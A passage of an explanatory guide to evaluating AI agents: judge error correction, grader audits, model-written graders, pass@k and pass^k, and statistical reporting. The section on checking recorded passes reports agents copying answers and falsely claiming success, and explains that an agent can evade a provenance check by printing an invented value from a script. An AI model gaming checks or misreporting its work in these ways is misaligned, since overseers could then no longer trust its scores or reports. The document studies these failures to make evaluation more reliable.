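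The judge was right on 106 of the 120 traces (88%). It was much more reliable when it failed a run than when it passed one. The expert overturned 4 of its 87 fails and 10 of its 33 passes. The judge passed 27.5% of the traces, and the expert passed 22.5%.

An evaluator can use such a table to correct the judge's pass rate on runs that no expert has read. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, here $23/27 \approx 0.852$. Specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails, here $83/93 \approx 0.892$. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge will report

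$$q = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

where the first term is the good runs it passes and the second is the bad runs it passes by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

With the judge's 27.5%, this is

$$\frac{0.275 + 0.892 - 1}{0.852 + 0.892 - 1} \approx 0.225$$

The result matches the expert's rate because the error rates come from the same traces. The formula becomes useful when the same judge grades new runs.

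| True pass rate | Rate this judge would report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 22.5% | 27.5% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 90% | 78% |

The judge makes weak agents look better and strong agents look worse, so it understates the difference between them. A judge with these error rates would pass about 11% of runs even if every run were bad. If it passed only 5% of a new agent's runs, the formula would give a negative pass rate. That could happen by chance in a small sample, but the judge's error rates more likely differ for that agent.

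The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The error rates stay the same on the new runs.** All 120 traces came from gpt-5.4-mini, and another agent might fail in ways that are easier or harder to notice.
- **The expert is right.** Only one expert labeled these traces, so there is no measure of whether a second would have agreed. BankerVerifierBench is a better model, with two bankers and a senior reviewer.
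- **The error rates are known precisely.** The expert passed only 27 traces, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.
- **The labeled traces are new to the judge.** These were development traces, which Yu and colleagues had used to refine the judge, so it probably makes more mistakes on other runs.

If the pattern in the table held across CXBench, the judge would wrongly pass more runs than it wrongly rejects, and the benchmark's false-pass rate would be somewhat too low. A team using the correction should label a fresh random sample of runs from each agent it wants to compare.

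### Audits of published benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review the traces and official verdicts for 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with 92 of the verdicts (18.5%).

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Database comparison and assertions about the conversation | 112 | 9.8% |
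| MCP-Atlas | Judge compares the answer with reference claims | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Matching of calls and simulator state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge with newly written criteria | 95 | 30.5% |

Both grading programs and judges made many mistakes, so switching from one to the other would not solve the problem. In BFCL, a "state mismatch" could mean that the agent had skipped a required action, or that its work differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field that didn't matter. Only one agent attempted each benchmark, so the error rates could differ for other agents.

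The researchers then built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which programs check the state after each turn and a judge assesses only what programs can't check. The judge can't overrule a failed program check. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), and in all 19 disagreements, the benchmark had rejected a good run.

Those 19 errors were spread unevenly across the agents. The benchmark passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 58, while the experts passed them on 66 and 64. Most of the eight-task gap between the two models therefore came from the grader, despite its high overall agreement with the experts, so one sensitivity figure may not suit every agent.

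Peng and colleagues audited their DMAIC-Bench scorer and published its defects and the corrections. In a first review of 30 decisions, experts found that the scorer should accept a valid alternative statistical test and use only evidence from the relevant stage. A correction for timing changed 48 of 3,291 verdicts. The researchers then froze the scorer and had experts review 60 new decisions, so the second review measured its accuracy on cases that hadn't influenced its design.

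The experts agreed with the benchmark's label on 39 of 40 decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course, and on 16 of 20 where it should have continued. But they disagreed with the scorer about what counts as failing to stop. The scorer marks an agent wrong if it runs a forbidden analysis, even if its report doesn't use the result. By that standard, agents handled an estimated 17% of the stopping decisions correctly. When the experts judged whether the report had relied on invalid evidence, the figure was 50%. Neither figure is simply an error, because the two standards measure different things, but a reader who saw only the 17% might conclude that agents' reports are much worse than they are.

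### Letting a model write the grader

Writing checks is slow, so designers increasingly ask models to do it. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked them to write a grading program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. The researchers ran these graders on 4,993 hidden test cases, including alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and attempts to trick the grader.

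Every model's graders were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates, and is rescaled here so that a grader that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with the common harness, at 62.1, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored highest overall, at 66.2.

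In the records of nine models, graders that rejected every solution produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. In one banking task, the grader's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that lookup, so the grader rejected them all. In a retail task, the grader was supposed to recognize office items but didn't count headphones as one.

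The models had tested their graders, but often only on solutions that shared the grader's mistaken assumption. In other cases, the test on a correct solution never passed, and the model submitted the grader anyway. Unlike the models, a designer has a reference solution. Running the grader on it would expose any grader that rejects everything, and a second correct solution would catch some graders that reject only certain correct solutions.

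A grader that passes these tests can still fail when the starting records change. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had two DeepSeek models write graders for 48 tasks on services such as Slack and Linear. The researchers then changed something in the starting records that the right answer depended on, but kept the instructions and the graders' code fixed.

One task required Plot B3 to keep its existing status, originally "Active". One grader checked for the word "Active" instead of reading the starting status. When the researchers changed the starting status to "Dormant", the grader rejected agents that preserved it and accepted agents that wrongly changed it back to "Active". A lamp grader with the number 40 written into it would fail in a similar way if the shop changed the lamp's price.

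DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro each wrote 96 graders. On the original records, 89 of Flash's graders and 83 of Pro's judged every outcome correctly. On the changed records, those counts fell moderately, to 83 and 81. They were 82 and 79 when the tests also included a replay of the old solution, which the change had made wrong. An evaluator who reuses a grader should therefore test it on at least one altered starting state.

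Ning and colleagues also used some of the graders to decide when an agent's work was ready to deliver. They tested each grader from two saved points in an agent's run. Of the 33 graders with no errors on the changed records, 32 led to a correct delivery from both points, compared with one of the 11 graders with errors. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because a grader that rejects good work also prevents its delivery. Harder tasks may also produce both worse graders and worse runs. Telling the agent to continue twice, without consulting a grader, produced more correct deliveries than either kind of grader they tested. A grader that scores finished runs fairly well may therefore add nothing when used to decide whether work is ready to deliver.

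### Checking passes that a benchmark has already recorded

Readers of a published score usually can't run all these tests, but they may have the saved runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to scores a benchmark has already recorded.

**Regrading.** The researchers rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output to check whether the result matches the recorded one. Regrading can't reveal a fault that the grader repeats. For example, Yin and colleagues excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the grader counted skipped tests as passes, and regrading would count them as passes again.

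To trace where an answer came from, a program finds the values in the output that match the reference answer and looks for each one in the results of commands the agent ran, in the files and instructions it read, and in text it wrote directly. Values that came from executed code count as computed. If a value's origin remains unclear, a judge votes three times, and the run fails only if at least two votes go against the agent.

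The researchers compare the agent's closing message with the regraded result. The run fails if the agent falsely claimed success and the work had a concrete defect.

In the repeat-run check, the agent attempts the task five times. The task fails the check if the scores are not all in the same band ("pass", "partial" or "fail").

The researchers tested the tracing check with planted violations, inserting the reference answer into runs that the check had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 insertions that had no source in the run, but only 2 of 45 in which executed code had written the value. An agent can therefore evade the check by printing an invented number from a script. The check could also flag an agent that worked out a value correctly in its reasoning and typed it in. The researchers read all 63 runs that the check had flagged for two of the agents and agreed with each verdict.

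They applied the four checks to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by programs, and to Terminal-Bench.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed regrading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the claim check | 7 | 12 |
| Changed band when repeated | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

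A passing run can still fail other checks. In a task about annotating genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks, regrading confirmed the score, and its claim of success was accurate. But it had copied the answer from the instructions, although the task required it to compute the value. In five repeats, it scored 1 three times and 0 twice.

Most of these rejections do not depend on the judge. Regrading and repetition account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench, and neither check needed a judge to reject those passes.

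### How much the strict counting contributes

Sediqin and colleagues count a pass as trusted only if it clears every check, and they count a check they couldn't complete as failed. A check might be incomplete because the grader doesn't run outside its original environment, for example, or because there are no answer values to trace. On Agents' Last Exam, incomplete checks made up 11 of the 34 regrading failures and 9 of the 31 tracing failures. Leaving out the tasks they couldn't regrade raises the trusted share only from 22.6% to 25.7%.

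The share of trusted passes could be as high as 45%. At least one pass appears in both groups of incomplete checks, so at most 19 passes are affected. If all 19 would otherwise have cleared every check, the trusted total would double to 38 of 84. More than half of the recorded passes still failed at least one check that the researchers completed, but the figure of 22.6% could be far too low.

On Terminal-Bench, the stability requirement matters more. The regrading, tracing and claim checks concern the run that earned the score, and together they rejected at most $24 + 19 + 12 = 55$ of the 180 passes, so at least 125 (69%) cleared all three. Most of the remaining gap comes from agents that succeeded once but not every time. This inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that the agent will succeed again, but it doesn't make the recorded pass wrong. A success rate over the five runs would also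 distinguish an agent that passes four times from one that passes once, whereas this rule rejects both.

The stability verdicts are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of repeats and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another. The rule can also be too lenient, because it checks only whether the repeats agree with each other. One of the 19 trusted passes had a recorded score of 1.0 but scored 0 in all five repeats. Requiring the repeats to match the recorded score would reduce the number of trusted passes to 18.

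A report on a grader would be clearer if it gave the result of each check. On Agents' Last Exam, regrading confirmed 50 of the 84 passes, contradicted 23 and left 11 unresolved. The 23 contradictions are worth examining first. The graders gave identical results each time the researchers reran them, so the original grading probably differed in its environment or in the files it received. Someone would have to open the output to learn which verdict was right.

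## Running the evaluation and reporting the results

Even if the grader never makes a mistake, a score based on one run per task depends partly on luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three coding models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. With one combination, a single run could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. Many papers report improvements of two or three points, which could easily be chance.

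Scores varied even with the temperature set to 0, which should make a model repeat itself exactly. The variation came partly from the serving software, which doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same way. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it is a poor substitute for repeated runs.

Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which is a different benchmark from Ren and colleagues' SaaSBench, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Many of the Terminal-Bench passes that Sediqin and colleagues examined were also unstable between runs.

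### pass@k and pass^k

Two rates describe how an agent does over several runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ pass. If an agent passed a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, the evaluator can estimate both by considering every way of drawing $k$ of those runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

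Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$, so $k$ can't be larger than $n$. The formula for pass@k subtracts from 1 the share of draws of $k$ runs that contain only failures, and the formula for pass^k gives the share that contain only passes. The evaluator computes each rate for every task and then averages over the tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimates assume earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

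Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent passes one in all 20 runs and the other in 10 of 20.

| Rate | Task passed 20 times | Task passed 10 times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| pass@2 | 100% | 76% | 88% |
| pass^2 | 100% | 24% | 62% |
| pass^20 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The 24% is $\binom{10}{2}/\binom{20}{2} = 45/190$. Raising the average single-run rate to the power of $k$ can underestimate pass^k. For these two tasks, it gives $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, while the pass^20 estimate is 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when runs share a condition such as task difficulty, the true pass^k is never lower than the result of this calculation and can be much higher.

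pass@k is useful when somebody can recognize a good run and throw the others away, as a programmer with reliable tests can. The shop can't refund the lamp 20 times and keep the best attempt. It should care more about pass^k, which is the chance that 20 customers with the same request would all get the right result.

### ThinkingBox's repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks. The simulated customer's wording varied between runs, so the results reflect both the agent's inconsistency and how well it handles different phrasings.

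| Model | Single run | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same single-run pass rate but need different improvements. Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once but only 68 every time, so its main problem is consistency. Astra passed fewer tasks at least once (360) but passed 231 every time. A shop that can test its own tasks in advance might prefer Astra and give it only the tasks it always passes.

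Li and colleagues estimated the pass^20 column as $(c/n)^k$ instead of using the formula above. Under their method, a task passed in 19 of 20 runs adds $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ to the total, even though the agent failed once. They chose it because the usual estimate is zero for any task with fewer than $k$ passes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But their method also makes some models look more reliable than they were. Kimi-K3 passed all 20 runs on 13.4% of tasks, but its published figure is 17.6%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures are 7.5% and 10.9%. Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, so the real gap between it and Kimi-K3 is wider than the column suggests. For GPT-5.4, Microsoft published 25.25% and the paper 30.62%, though both report the same 128 tasks passed every time. A report should therefore state which estimator it used.

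Retrying failed runs would help less than an operator might expect from pass@20, because most failed ThinkingBox runs end with a normal closing message. An operator who retried only the runs that looked unfinished would miss most of the failures.

### Settings that change a score

The harness can affect an agent's score more than the choice between two good models. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. According to OpenAI, such differences can arise because the harness affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes.

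*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines these effects more broadly, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. On one web benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct, so testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracies were only two points apart. Because both the model and the harness differed, this comparison doesn't show which caused the difference in cost.

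A higher reasoning setting, which lets a model think for longer before acting, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may use the extra reasoning better. Evaluators still can't assume that the highest setting gives the best score, and they should report which setting each model used.

Other settings deserve a line in the report too:

- **Limits.** An agent that asks one question at a time could use up the ten customer replies that ThinkingBox allows. Each model response is also limited to 4,096 tokens.
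- **The simulated customer's model.** ThinkingBox uses GPT-5.4-mini, which belongs to the same family as one of the tested agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect how well the two converse.
- **The date.** Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, so two runs of "the same model" months apart may not be comparable.

Scores also depend on the grader's version. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) test coding agents on 60 tasks written by senior engineers. After launch, they reworded about half of the requests, tidied the rubrics, and switched from grading one attempt three times to grading three attempts once each. Scores on the current leaderboard differ from those at launch, so comparing a new model's score with one from an old announcement would mix changes in the benchmark with differences between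 models.

### Which runs count

sudo L7 gives each attempt five hours. If an attempt reaches the limit, or ends in an agent or infrastructure error, Heiner and colleagues discard it and run it again. If no rerun produces a valid grade, they leave the attempt out of the pass rate. ThinkingBox instead counts system errors as failures.

How the evaluator treats timeouts can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 pass, 30 fail and 20 run out of time. Its pass rate is 50% if timeouts count as failures. If the evaluator instead discards and reruns the timed-out attempts, and the reruns pass as often as the other completed attempts, the rate rises to $50/80$, or 62.5%.

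Rerunning an attempt is fair when the model's host was down, but not when the agent timed out. A customer would experience a timeout as a failure, and replacing those runs would favor agents that often get stuck. Leaving out unfinished runs can also change a ranking. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others, so a ranking based only on finished runs depends partly on which ones finished. Publishing the number of discarded attempts, with the reasons, lets readers recompute the success rate under a different rule.

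### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers often can't find these details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. The scores came from different harnesses, and even the version of the official harness was hard to determine.

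One study scored twelve well-known papers on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the failures, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported how many tokens its runs used or how much the runs cost. None identified the exact software environment by its digest, a code computed from the contents. Several gave only a version label, which can later point to different software.

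The audit is small, and one person did the scoring. It also covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, several of which are years old, so newer reports may be better. Some low scores are debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness, though it tested models with a prompt and didn't use an agent harness. The missing costs and digests are harder to dispute, and they are easy to fix because the harness can save both automatically after each run.

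### How large a difference has to be

An interval around a score can answer two different questions: how well the agent does on these particular tasks, and how well it would do on other tasks like them. For the broader question, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average pass rate as

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}$$

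where $M$ is the number of tasks, $N$ the number of runs per task, $\rho$ the agent's true chance of passing a given task, and $\tau^2$ the variance of that chance across tasks. Only the part that comes from variation between runs is divided by $N$.

Suppose a benchmark has 120 tasks, and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half and a 30% chance of passing each task in the other. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.09 and the average of $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 0.15. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

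| Runs per task | Standard error for these 120 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 0.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 points |

After about five runs of each task, adding new tasks improves the broader estimate more than repeating the old ones. Neither helps if the tasks are unrepresentative. For example, if every return in the benchmark involves a polite customer, more runs won't show how the agent handles an angry one.

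The runs of one task also aren't independent evidence about other tasks. Li and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap that keeps each task's 20 runs together. They repeatedly draw 507 tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and measure how much the average varies. The intervals for Claude Opus 5 (62.8% to 70.2%) and GPT-5.4 (62.2% to 68.5%) mostly overlap. Heiner and colleagues don't use per-task results, so they calculate a best and a worst case. At a pass rate of 50%, the 95% interval is ±7.3 points if the three attempts at each task are independent and ±12.7 points if they always agree. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 (52.2% to 46.1%) is too small to mean much in either case.

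When two models attempt the same tasks, a paired test is better than comparing their confidence intervals because it controls for differences in task difficulty. On CXBench, glm-5.1 passed both outcome and process on 26 of 120 tasks and gpt-5.4 on 25. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 0.8 percentage points, plus or minus about 10. McNemar's test, a paired test that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses, excludes the tasks on which the models had the same result and checks whether the rest favor one model more than chance would explain.

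With a lead of one task, the p-value is 1 regardless of the results on the other tasks, so there is no evidence of a difference. A lead of five tasks isn't significant at the usual 5% level either. If one model won six tasks and lost none, the difference would be significant, with a p-value of $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.03$. If it lost ten, it would have to win 23 for the difference to be significant, which is a lead of 13 tasks or about 11 points.

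With several runs per task, the evaluator can subtract one model's pass rate from the other's on each task and compute an interval for the average difference. The individual differences are also worth reading, since one task can account for most of a lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. If the group had only six tasks, that one would produce nearly the whole lead.

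### A model results table

Suppose the shop tests ten versions of its return task ten times each, with different items, dates and customers in each version. The layer counts below are the same as in the earlier example of 100 runs.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| State | 70 of 100 runs passed |
| Process | 55 of 100 |
| Rubric | 70 of 100 (a run without a summary counts as a failure) |
| Semantic | 92 of 100 |
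| All four layers | 27 of 100; rough 95% interval for similar returns, 0% to 54% |
| First failures, checking state first | State 30, process 30, rubric 10, semantic 3 |
| Repeated runs | pass@10 50%, pass^10 10% |
| Cost | $54 for the model and $100 for staff review, or $5.70 per passing run |
| Excluded runs | 3 outages at the model's host, rerun; 2 timeouts, counted as failures |
| Agent | Model, harness version, reasoning setting, limits, dates of the runs |
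| Grader | Version 1.3; judge's model and instructions; simulated customer's model; agreement with staff |

The interval is so wide because results varied greatly between versions of the task. The agent passed one version in all ten runs, four others in 8, 5, 3 and 1 runs, and the remaining five in none. Treating the 100 runs as independent would give an interval of 18% to 36%, which is far too narrow. The shop needs more versions of the task before it can say much about how the agent handles returns in general, but it can start by looking at the five versions the agent never passed.

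The cost includes the 73 failed runs, since the shop pays for them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. Without a minimum set in advance, evaluators may be tempted to decide after seeing the results that 55% on process is good enough.

### Questions to ask about a published score

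Someone deciding whether to rely on a published score can ask:

- Which checks can fail a run?
- How many tasks were there, and how many runs of each? Is the headline figure an average, or the best of several attempts?
- Which harness, reasoning setting and limits did each model have, and will yours be similar?
- What happened to runs that crashed or timed out?
- Which models played the customer and judged the results, and how often did the judge agree with people?
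- Have the tasks or the grader changed since the older scores in the same table?
- Is the lead larger than chance would explain on the tasks that the models share?
- What did each successful run cost, including the failures?
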